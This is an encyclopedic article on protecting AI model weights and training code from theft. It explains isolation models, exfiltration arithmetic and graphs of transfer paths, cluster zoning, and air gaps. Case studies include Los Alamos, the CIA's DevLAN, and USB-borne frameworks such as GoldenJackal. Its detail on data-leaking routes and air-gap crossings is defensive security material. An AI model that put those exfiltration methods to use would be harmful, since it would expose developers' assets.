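# Network isolation and the theft of model weights and training code from research networks

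## Model weights, training code and the networks that hold them

Network isolation is the practice of cutting a computer network off from other networks, wholly or in part, so that data cannot pass freely between them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have long used it to keep secrets, and operators of critical infrastructure use it to keep intruders away from machinery. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also have reason to want it, because much of what they own is files that cost a great deal to make and almost nothing to copy. However, the people who work on those files need outside software, data and colleagues every day. Isolation can prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of the system meant to hold it, or slow it down. How much the slowing helps depends on the size of the file.

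### What there is to steal

A trained AI model has an architecture, which is the layout of its computations, and weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Someone who copies the weights can run the model if they also know the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. RAND, an American research institute, focused its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* on them because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to a model, namely computing power, training data and improvements in method. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy, limit its use or get it back. RAND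 counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

Training code is the software, configurations and recipes with which a developer trains a model. Stealing it gives the thief a method rather than a working model, and the method can be applied to one generation of models after another. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that this can make know-how more strategically valuable than any single model. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to make a model's answers more useful. Someone who had obtained the technique before publication could have improved every model they trained from then on. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of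 performance in language models about every eight months. Still, a stolen recipe is useless without chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them. A criminal gang would therefore probably get more out of the weights, while a state or company with its own data centres might prefer the code.

The smallest asset is the encryption key. A developer that encrypts its stored weights has to guard a key instead of a huge file. The key is typically 256 bits long, short enough to write on a slip of paper. It is valuable only to a thief who can also get an encrypted copy of the weights, for example from a backup service or a disk that has left the building. For the second of its five security levels and above, RAND recommends keeping every key in a key management system, a dedicated service that stores keys and controls their use.

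Encrypting stored weights protects them only until they are used, because a processor has to decrypt them to compute with them. They are then exposed in memory unless special hardware shields them. RAND's experts widely agreed that this shielding, known as confidential computing, was the next step, but in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production.

### Why research networks are hard to close

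Training runs and experiments usually share a cluster, a pool of machines with common storage and a scheduler that allocates machine time. Sharing keeps expensive chips busy, but it also leaves few barriers between many people's programs and the same files. Some of those people have broad permissions because diagnosing a fault in a training run can require installing software and inspecting running programs on hundreds of machines at once.

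The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number is cut drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggests letting people work with the weights through a narrow software interface that prevents copying, since most uses of a model do not require free access to the whole file. This eases the conflict somewhat, but it helps less for researchers whose work changes the weights themselves.

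Research networks also need software and data from outside. AI development relies largely on open-source software from public repositories, which often brings further packages with it. In a software supply chain attack, someone plants malicious code in a component that the target will install. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated such attacks as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Training data also often comes from public websites or commercial aggregators. Researchers work from homes, coworking spaces and conferences, where physical security is weaker than in a guarded facility, and they share results with colleagues elsewhere. A research network can't go without these outside connections for long and still produce research, whereas a power plant's control network can run for long periods without them.

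### Domains, sides and paths

Specialists describe such arrangements in terms of security domains, each of which is a set of systems under one security policy and one level of trust. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2019), guidance for organisations that link such systems, calls the more sensitive or trusted of two connected domains the high side and the other the low side. The terms are relative, so a company's office network is the low side when it connects to the store that holds the weights, and the high side when it connects to the internet.

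A transfer path is any route by which data can pass from one domain to another, either directly or through intermediate systems, people or media. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, gives an early formal version, in which a path is a chain of files and programs where each program reads one file and modifies the next. Suppose a research script reads the weights and writes a log, a scheduled job copies the log to a results page, and a contractor opens the page on a laptop at home. No single step connects the weight store to the laptop, so an administrator who inspects connections one at a time will miss the path.

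### Secrecy and integrity want opposite flows

The classic rules for secrecy grew out of a series of reports that began with Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*. In the restatement by Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, every file has a classification and every user a clearance, and two rules govern access:

- **No reading up.** A user may read a file only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification.
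- **No writing down.** A user, or a program running for that user, may not write into a file classified below the level at which they are currently working.

The writing rule stops even a cleared officer from writing an unclassified memo. Without it, a malicious program running with the officer's rights could read a secret file and copy its contents into one with a lower label, while still obeying the rule on reading. Under both rules together, information can only stay at its level or move up. The third volume of *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) exempts "trustworthy" subjects from the writing rule, but only if someone first demonstrates that they will not leak information.

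Bell and LaPadula also proved what became known as the Basic Security Theorem, which some developers took as grounds for confidence in systems built on the model. The theorem shows by induction that a system remains secure if it starts in a secure state and takes only steps that preserve the rules. McLean (1987) objected that one can prove the same theorem for systems that contradict the model's idea of security. This is a serious objection to treating the proof as a guarantee, but it does not affect the direction of flow that the two rules impose.

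Integrity is protection against unauthorised modification, and Biba saw that it requires the reverse of the secrecy rules. In his strict integrity policy, a program may read only data whose integrity is at least as high as its own, and may modify only data whose integrity is no higher than its own. The policy guards against contamination, since a trustworthy program that loads a corrupted subroutine no longer does what its author intended, even if nobody has modified the program itself. If a program reads file A and modifies file B, then B's integrity is at most the program's, and the program's is at most A's. Integrity therefore never rises along a transfer path, so data from a low-integrity source cannot reach a higher-integrity file.

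MITRE uses a database of interstate transport routes to show why one label cannot represent both secrecy and integrity. Everyone may need to read the database, so its secrecy is low. Military logistics in an emergency depend on it, so hardly anyone should be able to change it, and its integrity must be high. With a single label for both, the secrecy rule requires a reader's level to be at least the file's, and the integrity rule requires it to be at most the file's, so people can read only files at their own level. The same holds for writing, so no information passes between levels. Ray (2018), in lecture notes at Colorado State University, calls this a trivial policy. The remedy is to give each file two independent labels.

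Labelling secrecy and integrity separately clarifies the logic but leaves a research network with a practical problem: applying both sets of rules strictly blocks all transfers to and from the public internet. A store of model weights needs high secrecy and high integrity, and the public internet offers neither. The secrecy rules allow a researcher to import a software package, because the data moves to a higher secrecy level, but the integrity rules forbid it. The integrity rules allow a researcher to send a result to an outside colleague, but the secrecy rules forbid it.

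In practice, then, every working research network allows exceptions. Biba described a looser "ring" policy, under which a program may read data of any integrity but is responsible for checking it. Engineers do something close to this when they vet a package before installing it. The exceptions can also combine, so that a lapse in integrity leads to a loss of secrecy. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* includes among its threats an attacker on the low side who passes malicious software up to the high side, where it collects data and sends it back down the return path.

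### Attackers and security levels

How strict the exceptions need to be depends on who is trying to exploit them. In its 2024 report on weights, RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later reused the attacker classes for a parallel set of levels covering know-how.

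| Attacker class | People and time | Budget up to | Who mounts such operations | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers, groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
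| OC4 | 100 specialists of several professions, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | SL5 |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its class of attacker, or most of that class's operations. The wording is weaker for SL5, where one could plausibly claim that the system thwarts most of the attacker's operations. According to RAND's press release announcing the report on 30 May 2024, an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 percent chance.

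Insiders are classed as OC3 because they start with access, even though they have far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate. A system built to SL2 is therefore not designed to stop theft by the company's own staff, which is a large gap in a network with many privileged users.

Network requirements become stricter at higher security levels. At SL2 the weights must stay on servers and off personal devices. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and SL5 requires a completely isolated network except where the model is in production use. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024, though a draft standard for it now exists. RAND's experts also disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

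### How long a theft takes

Once an attacker has a path out, simple arithmetic governs the rest:

**time to leave = size / rate**

Size is the amount of data in bits (eight to the byte), and rate is the number of bits per second that the attacker can send along the path, which may be far below the connection's capacity. The table applies the formula to three assets. It uses one terabyte (TB) for the weights, which is the size of a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. This is in line with RAND's 2024 estimate that frontier models take up terabytes of storage. Ten megabytes (MB) is a high estimate for the code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe training pipelines that run to tens of thousands of lines, and 10 MB would hold 250,000 lines of 40 characters each.

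| Asset | Size in bits | At 1 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key (256 bits) | 256 | 0.26 seconds | 0.26 milliseconds | 0.26 microseconds |
| Training code (10 MB) | 80 million | 22 hours | 80 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Model weights (1 TB) | 8 trillion | about 254 years | 93 days | 2.2 hours |

A rate of 1 Gbit/s is ordinary for an office network, and 1 kbit/s is about 125 characters of plain text per second. The transfer times assume a steady rate and uncompressed files. A thief who can compress the weights first needs proportionally less time.

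Changing the rate scales every row by the same factor, so the weights always take 100,000 times as long as the code. To make a theft of the weights take at least a year, a company must hold the total outflow to about 254 kbit/s, which is tight but still lets people exchange text. At that rate, the code could be copied out in a little over five minutes. To make a theft of the code take a year, the company would have to cut the outflow to about 2.5 bits per second, or one character every three seconds. Even then, the encryption key could be copied out in under two minutes.

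## How connections between systems become paths out

The formula for how long a theft takes assumes that the attacker already has a transfer path. In a research network, such paths mostly come from ordinary work. Different people add connections for good reasons, and together those connections lead from the weights or the code to the internet.

### Networks as graphs

Engineers can analyse how data could leave a network by modelling the network as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node is a system, such as a server or a laptop, and each edge is a permitted connection that can carry data. Edges have directions because some connections carry data only one way. An edge can also represent an employee who carries disks between two buildings.

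An asset is exposed if any chain of connections leads from the system that holds it to the outside, however well the company guards everything else. A new connection between two systems can therefore expose an asset held on a third. Suppose the weight store sends copies to an evaluation server, and an engineer lets that server write to a customer-facing dashboard to avoid copying results by hand. The weights now have a route to customers, although nobody has changed the weight store.

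A computer can find such chains easily. A program starts at the asset, marks every system that can receive data from it, then marks every system that can receive data from those, and continues until it finds no more. If it has marked an outside system, the asset is exposed. The running time grows in proportion to the number of systems and connections, so this works even on very large networks. Getting a complete list of connections is much harder. Firewall rules don't show the disk in someone's bag or the personal account that a researcher uses to sync files. They can also mislead about which way data flows, because even a download starts with a request that carries data out.

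### The usual connections

AI training clusters closely resemble scientific supercomputers, for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes security guidance. Most of the connections below appear in NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223) by Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), or in its *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a public draft that adapts the US government's general security controls to supercomputers.

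Thousands of processors have to read the same data and save their results in the same place, so they use shared storage. It holds everything, including checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Guo and colleagues describe file systems that hold petabytes (thousands of terabytes) and move up to terabytes per second, so a terabyte of weights takes about a second to move. The machines attached to the file system usually enforce its permissions themselves, so an attacker who can attach their own machine controls all the data. Guo and colleagues therefore advise against attaching such storage to anything outside its security boundary, but some sites offer it to users as an ordinary network drive.

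Shared graphics chips can leak data from one user to the next. When a job ends, some of its data may remain in the chips' memory, and the next user's job may be able to read it unless the operator clears that memory first.

A package mirror is a local copy of a public software repository. It can save many downloads, since a single package may depend on many others. Guo and colleagues mention a data-mining package with 150 dependencies. The files flow inward, so the main danger is a supply chain attack. However, many sites run a proxy, which forwards requests to the internet as users and programs make them. A malicious program inside the cluster can then send data out by hiding it in the requests. Staff can prevent this by using a true mirror that updates on a fixed schedule, regardless of requests from inside, though researchers then wait longer for new versions.

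Users enter through login hosts, which have public internet addresses and accept users from anywhere. Separate transfer hosts move large datasets in and out. Firewalls slow these transfers so much that many sites don't put one in front of the transfer hosts. The draft overlay suggests that a site can inspect a copy of the traffic without slowing the original. This may catch a theft of weights in progress, but probably not a theft of training code.

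Every machine in a cluster also has to check passwords, look up addresses, set its clock and report errors, so the services that do these jobs connect to nearly everything. Programs can write any text into their log entries, and the security monitoring system that collects those entries may sit outside the cluster, so it can become a path out. Log volumes can also grow rapidly and unexpectedly, according to NIST, which makes a surge less suspicious.

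Authentication services carry very little data, but they control access to all the other edges. The draft overlay requires multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof, such as a code from a device) to enter the cluster. Once inside, a user may move between machines under the same identity without another check, and operators often turn off periodic repeat logins because interruptions kill long jobs. An attacker who hijacks one session can therefore use every edge open to its owner, which can mean the whole system if the owner is an administrator. Guo and colleagues warn that in some configurations, full control of one computing node amounts to full control of all of them.

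Backups put copies of model weights and training code in another place, and archives may keep them for decades. Supercomputers often hold too much data to back up in full, so NIST expects users to copy their important results to external archives themselves. This is sensible for weather simulations, but for weights and code it creates many copies in places that no central list records.

A staff laptop may connect to the cluster in the morning and to a hotel's wireless network in the evening. The employee needs it to edit code and view results, but an account that can view a file can usually copy it too, and the employee can then send the file from the laptop to a private email or cloud account. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, used his work laptop to take confidential files about the company's AI systems.

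People use removable media to move data to and from systems that have no network link, and to move datasets too large to send over one. These media can also carry malware into networks, even those with no outside connection. Their capacity is easy to underestimate. Not counting the time to fill the drive, someone who takes an hour to carry a one-terabyte drive across town moves data at an average of 2.2 Gbit/s, more than twice the speed of an ordinary office network.

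### Adding up the routes

A graph shows whether a route exists but not how likely an attacker is to succeed on it. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker has a year to steal the training code by any of three routes: the log service, the software proxy or the backups. A route works only if every step on it works, so the chances of the steps are multiplied. If the attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting into the log service, and from there a 20 percent chance of getting the code out unnoticed, the log route has a 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 percent, chance of success. Suppose the chances for the proxy and the backups are 5 percent and 4 percent.

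The attacker needs only one success. The chance that all three routes fail is 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.857, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 14.3 percent. In general:

**P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)**

Closing the log route leaves a combined chance of 1 − 0.95 × 0.96, or 8.8 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because an attacker who finds one route closed will put more effort into the other two. Twenty routes with a 1 percent chance each give a combined chance of 18.2 percent, higher than that of the three main routes together, even though an administrator might well dismiss each of the twenty as negligible.

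Multiplying the chances of failure is valid only if the routes are independent, meaning that success on one does not change the chance of success on another. A password that opens several routes breaks this assumption, and the effect depends on what the estimates already include. If all three estimates mostly reflect the theft of the same password, the routes tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, an attacker who succeeds on a less likely route always succeeds on the more likely ones too. The combined chance is then 6 percent, and closing the log route lowers it only to 5 percent.

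Perhaps more often, the estimates leave out the password because someone assessed each route on its technical defences alone. Suppose the attacker has a separate 10 percent chance of stealing an administrator's password that opens all three routes.

| Defence | Chance of theft without the shared credential | Chance of theft with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 22.8% |
| Close the log route | 8.8% | 17.9% |
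| Halve the attacker's chance on every route | 7.3% | 16.6% |
| Replace the credential with separate ones | n/a | 14.3% |

Here, splitting up the shared credential reduces the chance of theft more than halving the risk on all three routes would. Even with perfect technical defences on every route, a 10 percent chance of theft would remain, because an attacker with the stolen credential could still get through.

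The credential is a node in the graph that all three routes share. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that, if two nodes are not directly connected, the smallest number of intermediate nodes whose removal separates them equals the largest number of routes between them that share no intermediate node. Blocking three fully separate routes therefore requires removing at least three nodes, but removing one shared node blocks every route through it. Noticing the shared node is the hard part. If the administrator keeps the three new credentials on the same laptop, an attacker who controls the laptop still gets all three.

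### Los Alamos, 1993 to 1999

The scientist Wen Ho Lee worked in the division of Los Alamos National Laboratory that designs thermonuclear weapons. The laboratory had divided its computers into four colour-coded partitions. According to the *Indictment* in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, the open (green) partition required no security clearance and was for unclassified work only. The secure (red) partition handled both classified and unclassified work, and only staff with a high-level clearance could use it. Until 1995 a single file store served all four partitions. Red users could open green files, but green users could not open red ones, in line with the rule against reading up.

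Scientists often moved unclassified work up to the red partition, which had more computing power, then brought the results back down. Staff called this second step "down-partitioning", according to Route Fifty's *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (2000). It was an exception to the rule against writing data to a lower classification level, and the laboratory relied on the user to verify that a file contained nothing classified and to mark it as unclassified.

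Lee got files of weapons codes and data onto portable tapes through connections that each had a legitimate purpose. In 1993 and 1994 he marked the files as unclassified and moved them from the secure partition to the open part of the file store. *Statement for the Record*, which the attorney general and the director of the FBI gave to Congress (Reno and Freeh, 2000), describes the rest of the route. Lee had no tape drive, so he copied the files to tape on a colleague's computer in another division. That computer could not reach the secure partition, but it could reach the open part, where the files already were.

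Lee copied more than 800 megabytes, the equivalent of over 400,000 pages, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). The downloading took nearly 40 hours, spread over 70 days, which works out to roughly 44 kbit/s. A cap of 254 kbit/s, at which copying a terabyte of weights would take a year, would not have slowed him.

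In 1995 the laboratory split the file store into two systems on separate networks, which removed one path out. By 1997, however, it let users attach tape drives directly to secure machines, which created a shorter path. That year Lee made another tape without going through the open partition.

It also kept good records but did not use them. The system logged each transfer under Lee's user number, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct the files years later, but no one noticed the transfers until 1999. By then some of the files had been on the open system for up to six years, within reach of anyone on the internet who had Lee's password or could break in. The Senate committee concluded that the FBI could have detected the downloads by examining Lee's computer in 1994, when it already had information about Lee's contacts with Chinese scientists. The Justice Department's *Final Report*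 (2000) adds that the FBI might have caught the 1997 download as it happened. Officials withdrew Lee's access in December 1998, but the computer help desk did not know this and reactivated the account in January, after which Lee deleted files.

In December 1999 a grand jury charged Lee on 59 counts, and Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement in jail. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, keeping a single tape without authorisation. The *Transcript of Proceedings* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2000) records an agreed sentence of 278 days, already served, with no fine or probation. The Congressional Research Service's *China* notes that prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. Reno and Freeh acknowledged that the FBI had no direct evidence of secrets passing to a foreign government. Lee has maintained that the tapes were backups.

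The prosecution drew heavy criticism. The judge, James Parker, told Lee "you were terribly wronged" and said that the executive branch had misled the court over the detention. The Senate Judiciary Committee called the investigation inept and Lee's treatment in jail troubling, but rejected the accusation of ethnic profiling. The sensitivity of the files is also disputed. *Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified* (Broad, 2000) reported that they were designated "secret" and "confidential" only after Lee's dismissal, and had a lower level of protection before then. Reno and Freeh insisted that the government's assessment had not changed, and the Senate committee agreed with them about the files' sensitivity.

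The route is better established, since Lee's lawyers admitted the transfers and contested only the intent. If Broad's account of the labels is right, the case looks like even stronger evidence against the partition, because a system that depends on labels cannot protect files that nobody has labelled properly.

### The CIA's development network, 2016

The CIA wrote its hacking tools on its DevLAN development network, one of the "mission systems" that the agency ran apart from its main office network. In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee had stolen them in spring 2016. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA engineer, of the theft in 2022.

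The task force estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is so wide because the agency did not monitor user activity on DevLAN or keep robust audit records on its servers. It learned of the theft only from the announcement, about a year later. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

DevLAN users shared administrator passwords. Most sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, old data stayed available indefinitely, and the agency had no effective controls on removable media. In the graph, almost every user therefore has an edge to almost every file, and there is another edge from there to the outside. Running DevLAN apart from the main network did not remove either edge. Shared passwords also make any logs less useful, because an entry can no longer be traced to one person.

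DevLAN was certified and met all the agency's requirements at the time. The task force blamed a culture that favoured creativity and collaboration over security, and an arrangement that let the owners of mission systems decide how, or whether, to police themselves. A research group that runs its own cluster outside the company's central IT department is in a similar position.

The size of the files may have limited the damage. DevLAN also held a folder called Gold, which contained several terabytes of final versions of the tools. The task force believed that WikiLeaks had everything from the source code repository and the documentation site, but judged with moderate confidence that it did not have Gold. It gave three reasons: WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools although Gold contained newer ones that were easier to use, Gold was better protected, and its size made it harder to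 export. The effect of size cannot be separated from that of the better protection, so the case is only weak evidence that large files are safer.

### Dividing a cluster into zones

After the loss, the CIA task force recommended segmentation, or dividing people, tools and knowledge so that each person can reach only what they need. Guo and colleagues set out a standard four-zone version for high-performance computing. The right-hand column of the table follows the access rules in NIST's draft overlay.

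| Zone | What it contains | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login hosts, web portals and transfer hosts | All authorised users and administrators |
| Management | Scheduling, configuration, identity and log services | Administrators only, by a separate approved route |
| Computing | The machines that run jobs | Administrators, and users on machines that the scheduler has assigned to them |
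| Data storage | The file systems and archives | Administrators only; users reach their files through the file system but cannot log in to the servers |

Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. Behind it, the operator builds several physical networks, for example one for management and a fast one between the processors and the storage. These use private addresses, so a program on a computing node cannot contact the internet unless the operator has set up a proxy or something similar. The management network needs particular care because it reaches small controllers inside each server that work independently of the operating system. Anyone who commands these controllers can switch the server off or install new software on it.

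Dividing a network into zones can remove a large share of the direct connections between machines. In an undivided network of 400 machines, 79,800 pairs can communicate directly. If the operator splits them into four groups of 100 and allows no direct links between groups, 19,800 pairs remain, plus the connections through a few gateways. Exposure may not fall by the same three-quarters, because if the gateways let everything through, every machine can still reach every other one in a few more steps. Zoning helps because the gateways can block traffic and because the operator has only a few places to monitor.

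The zones also leave open the most important chain of connections, which runs from storage to the internet. Users outside the cluster can still reach their data through the login and transfer hosts, so this chain passes through only one zone. Storage is also hard to separate from the computing machines, because the same administrators need control of both. The zones restrict the routes out, but anyone who steals a user's login can still take whatever that user can read.

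For researchers, the main drawbacks of these protections are inconvenience and lost computing time. They cannot attach the cluster's storage to their own workstations or log in to a machine that the scheduler has not assigned to them. They have to get new software through a proxy or a mirror. Restarting machines between jobs to clear leftover data takes time the chips could have spent computing, and scanning a petabyte of files for malware slows everyone's work. Guo and colleagues also suggest steering users away from containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, because they can hide vulnerable software. Many researchers rely on containers because they make experiments easy to move and repeat.

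NIST deliberately limited how much its security measures slow users down, since users may value security only while the slowdown is small. According to the draft overlay, encrypting traffic inside the cluster may be impractical, and a list of approved programs may be unworkable where users write their own. The final version, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), adapts 60 controls and includes protecting AI models among its aims. It builds on the middle of the US government's three security baselines, which suits a university or a national laboratory's open science cluster. A company that expects a state to try to steal its weights would need to remove many more of the remaining connections between systems, starting with the access zone's connection to the internet.

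## Air gaps: how they are built and how they have been crossed

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. Building one means removing the access zone's internet connection and every other cable or radio link to the outside. Data can still cross through people, drives and discs, because researchers need to bring in software and take out results. In nearly all known crossings of an air gap, attackers used a USB drive.

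### Separate equipment

*RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) describes isolating a system as disconnecting its network cables, disabling its wireless interfaces, disallowing USB connections and ensuring it has no direct link to outside communications. Mordechai Guri, of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, has spent about a decade finding ways to leak data from such systems.

Separating the cluster's services and equipment from the office network takes the most work. The services that all machines in a cluster share usually connect to the office network too, so an isolated cluster needs its own copy of each, as well as its own switches, storage, backups and printers. If the machines still set their clocks from the company's ordinary time server, they have a network connection that a malicious program may be able to use. A firewall that blocks all traffic does not create an air gap, because the separation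 depends on settings that whoever controls the firewall can change.

People often call a network isolated when it only lacks a direct connection to the internet. In June 2026, researchers disclosed that the espionage group Velvet Ant had kept access to such networks for up to ten years. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) explains that the intruders entered through internet-facing systems and used them to reach the networks behind them. Those networks had transfer paths to the internet, so they were not air-gapped.

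Removing a wireless adapter is safer than turning it off in software, because a person, or malware with administrator rights, may be able to turn it back on. Other people's wireless equipment can also be a risk. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *TEMPEST-LoRa* that air-gap standards concentrate on disconnecting the computer itself and do not yet explain how to deal with commercial wireless devices within about a hundred metres.

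### Emanations and controlled rooms

A computer with no network connections still gives off faint radio waves. In 1985 the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed that an eavesdropper can use them to reconstruct the picture on a screen without touching or infecting the computer. The US National Security Agency and NATO set limits on these emissions in a family of standards called TEMPEST.

Installers also separate red equipment, which handles secrets in readable form, from black equipment, which handles only encrypted or non-sensitive data and may connect to outside networks. If a red cable runs close to a black one, a trace of the red cable's signal can pass into the black cable and leave the building. NATO and US standards therefore require separate zones for the two kinds of equipment. Guri describes operators keeping radio receivers at least several metres from isolated computers.

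Where there is too little space for that, a Faraday enclosure, a shell of conductive metal around one computer or a whole room, can block the emissions. In Guri's tests, copper about a millimetre thick blocked the signals from an infected computer. Guri considers enclosures too costly for wide use, but they would cost little compared with training a frontier model. The builder also has to treat doors, power lines and cooling ducts, since signals can escape through any of them.

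In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) governs the rooms where agencies and contractors handle especially sensitive intelligence. Its technical specifications cover walls, doors, locks, alarms, sound insulation and visitors, and they include a TEMPEST review. An official must accredit the room before anyone uses it. The directive does not bind an AI company that holds no such intelligence, but the company can copy its rules. One of the cheapest to copy is the usual requirement to leave personal electronics, including watches, outside. *SmartAttack* (2025) examines how attackers could use smartwatches to get data across an air gap.

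### An update's way in

To patch a numerical library on an isolated training machine, an engineer first lists every file the patch requires, because the machine cannot download a missing one. This can be slow. When the security firm Sygnia cleaned up after Velvet Ant, most of the affected servers had no internet access, and they ran several versions of Linux. Sygnia had to profile each machine, match the replacement software to it and rehearse the recovery in a laboratory, SecurityBrief UK reported. Once the list is complete, a reviewer compares it with a list of approved products. This check can miss a malicious package from a trusted supplier.

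The engineer then downloads the files on a computer reserved for the purpose and checks their digital signatures. A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's signing key signed the files and that nobody has altered them since. It does not show that the files were clean when they were signed. *Mind The Gap* (2024) cites the SolarWinds attack as an example of methods that can breach an air gap. In that attack, intruders added malicious code to a widely used network management product before the company signed it, so customers who checked the signature found it valid.

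Next, antivirus scanners compare the files with known malware and look for suspicious features. They can miss malware that nobody has analysed, and malware built for isolated networks can stay unknown for a long time. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared 17 frameworks, or sets of malicious programs, built to cross air gaps. Several had been active for many years before anyone exposed them.

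The engineer copies the files to a new drive and takes it to a transfer station, a computer at the boundary that scans the drive again. Plugging in the drive can infect the station. More than three-quarters of the frameworks in ESET's comparison used malicious shortcut or autorun files, and some Windows flaws have let such code run without the user opening anything. All 17 frameworks attacked Windows, so a station running another operating system would probably have escaped infection, though it might still have passed the malware on.

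Inside the air-gapped network, a colleague installs the patch on a test machine and watches for unusual behaviour. Malware that activates only under certain conditions can pass this test. According to IBM's *Hive0154, alias Mustang Panda, merilis backdoor Toneshell yang diperbarui*, SnakeDisk, a USB worm found in August 2025, runs only on devices with Thai internet addresses. A test machine in another country would show nothing wrong.

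Finally, the colleague computes a checksum of each file, a short fingerprint of its contents, and compares it with the one the engineer recorded outside. A match shows that nobody swapped the files on the way, but they could still have had a fault from the start. If all the checksums match, the colleague installs the patch on the training machine.

The drive should then stay inside, because malware could use it to carry data back out. Some organisations use write-once discs for the same reason, and a data diode can replace the drive.

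Results leave by a similar procedure, with secrecy as the main concern. A reviewer opens each file, checks that it contains only what the researcher declared, and records the release. This works for a page of test scores, but it works badly for a large binary file because the reviewer cannot see whether the file contains part of the weights.

These steps can take hours or days, so isolated machines tend to run older software with known flaws. In ESET's announcement of its comparison, the researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas warns that an air gap does not stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits".

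### The USB drive in practice

All 17 frameworks in ESET's comparison used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and all served some form of espionage. ESET attributes them to advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, patient groups that often work for states.

Most of these are what ESET calls connected frameworks. The attacker first infects an office computer that has internet access, for example with an email attachment. When someone plugs a drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto it. If the drive is later used on an isolated machine, the malware can infect that machine and copy its documents onto the drive. When the drive is plugged into the office computer again, that computer sends the documents to the attacker. The rarer offline frameworks involve no connected computer and seem to rely on an accomplice on site.

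About half of the frameworks could only carry data out, so their operators could not send new instructions across the gap and had to decide in advance which files to take.

Stuxnet, the most famous of these attacks, came to light in 2010. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* reports that operatives, believed to be from the United States and Israel, used a USB device to bring the worm into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it destroyed numerous centrifuges. Sabotage requires only a way into the network, while stealing weights or code also requires a way to get the data out.

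In 2024, ESET described how a group called GoldenJackal solved that problem at a South Asian embassy in Belarus, starting in August 2019. ESET pieced together the following sequence:

1. Malware on an internet-connected computer copied itself to a USB drive, probably disguised as a folder.
2. An employee plugged the drive into an isolated computer and opened the false folder. The malware installed itself and wrote a description of the computer to the drive.
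3. The drive returned to the connected computer, which sent the description to the attackers and received further programs in reply.
4. The drive went back to the isolated computer, where the programs ran without anyone opening anything.
5. The drive brought files out, and a program on the connected computer sent them to the attackers.

The attack needed two round trips by the same drive. A rule that drives may travel only inward would have stopped it after the second step. The fifth step is partly inferred, since ESET found the program that collected files from the drive but not the one that put them there.

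Between May 2022 and March 2024, GoldenJackal used a second set of tools against a government organisation in an EU country. ESET found it unusual for one group to build two sets in five years. ESET has not linked the group to any state, though one term in the code suggests its developers may speak Russian.

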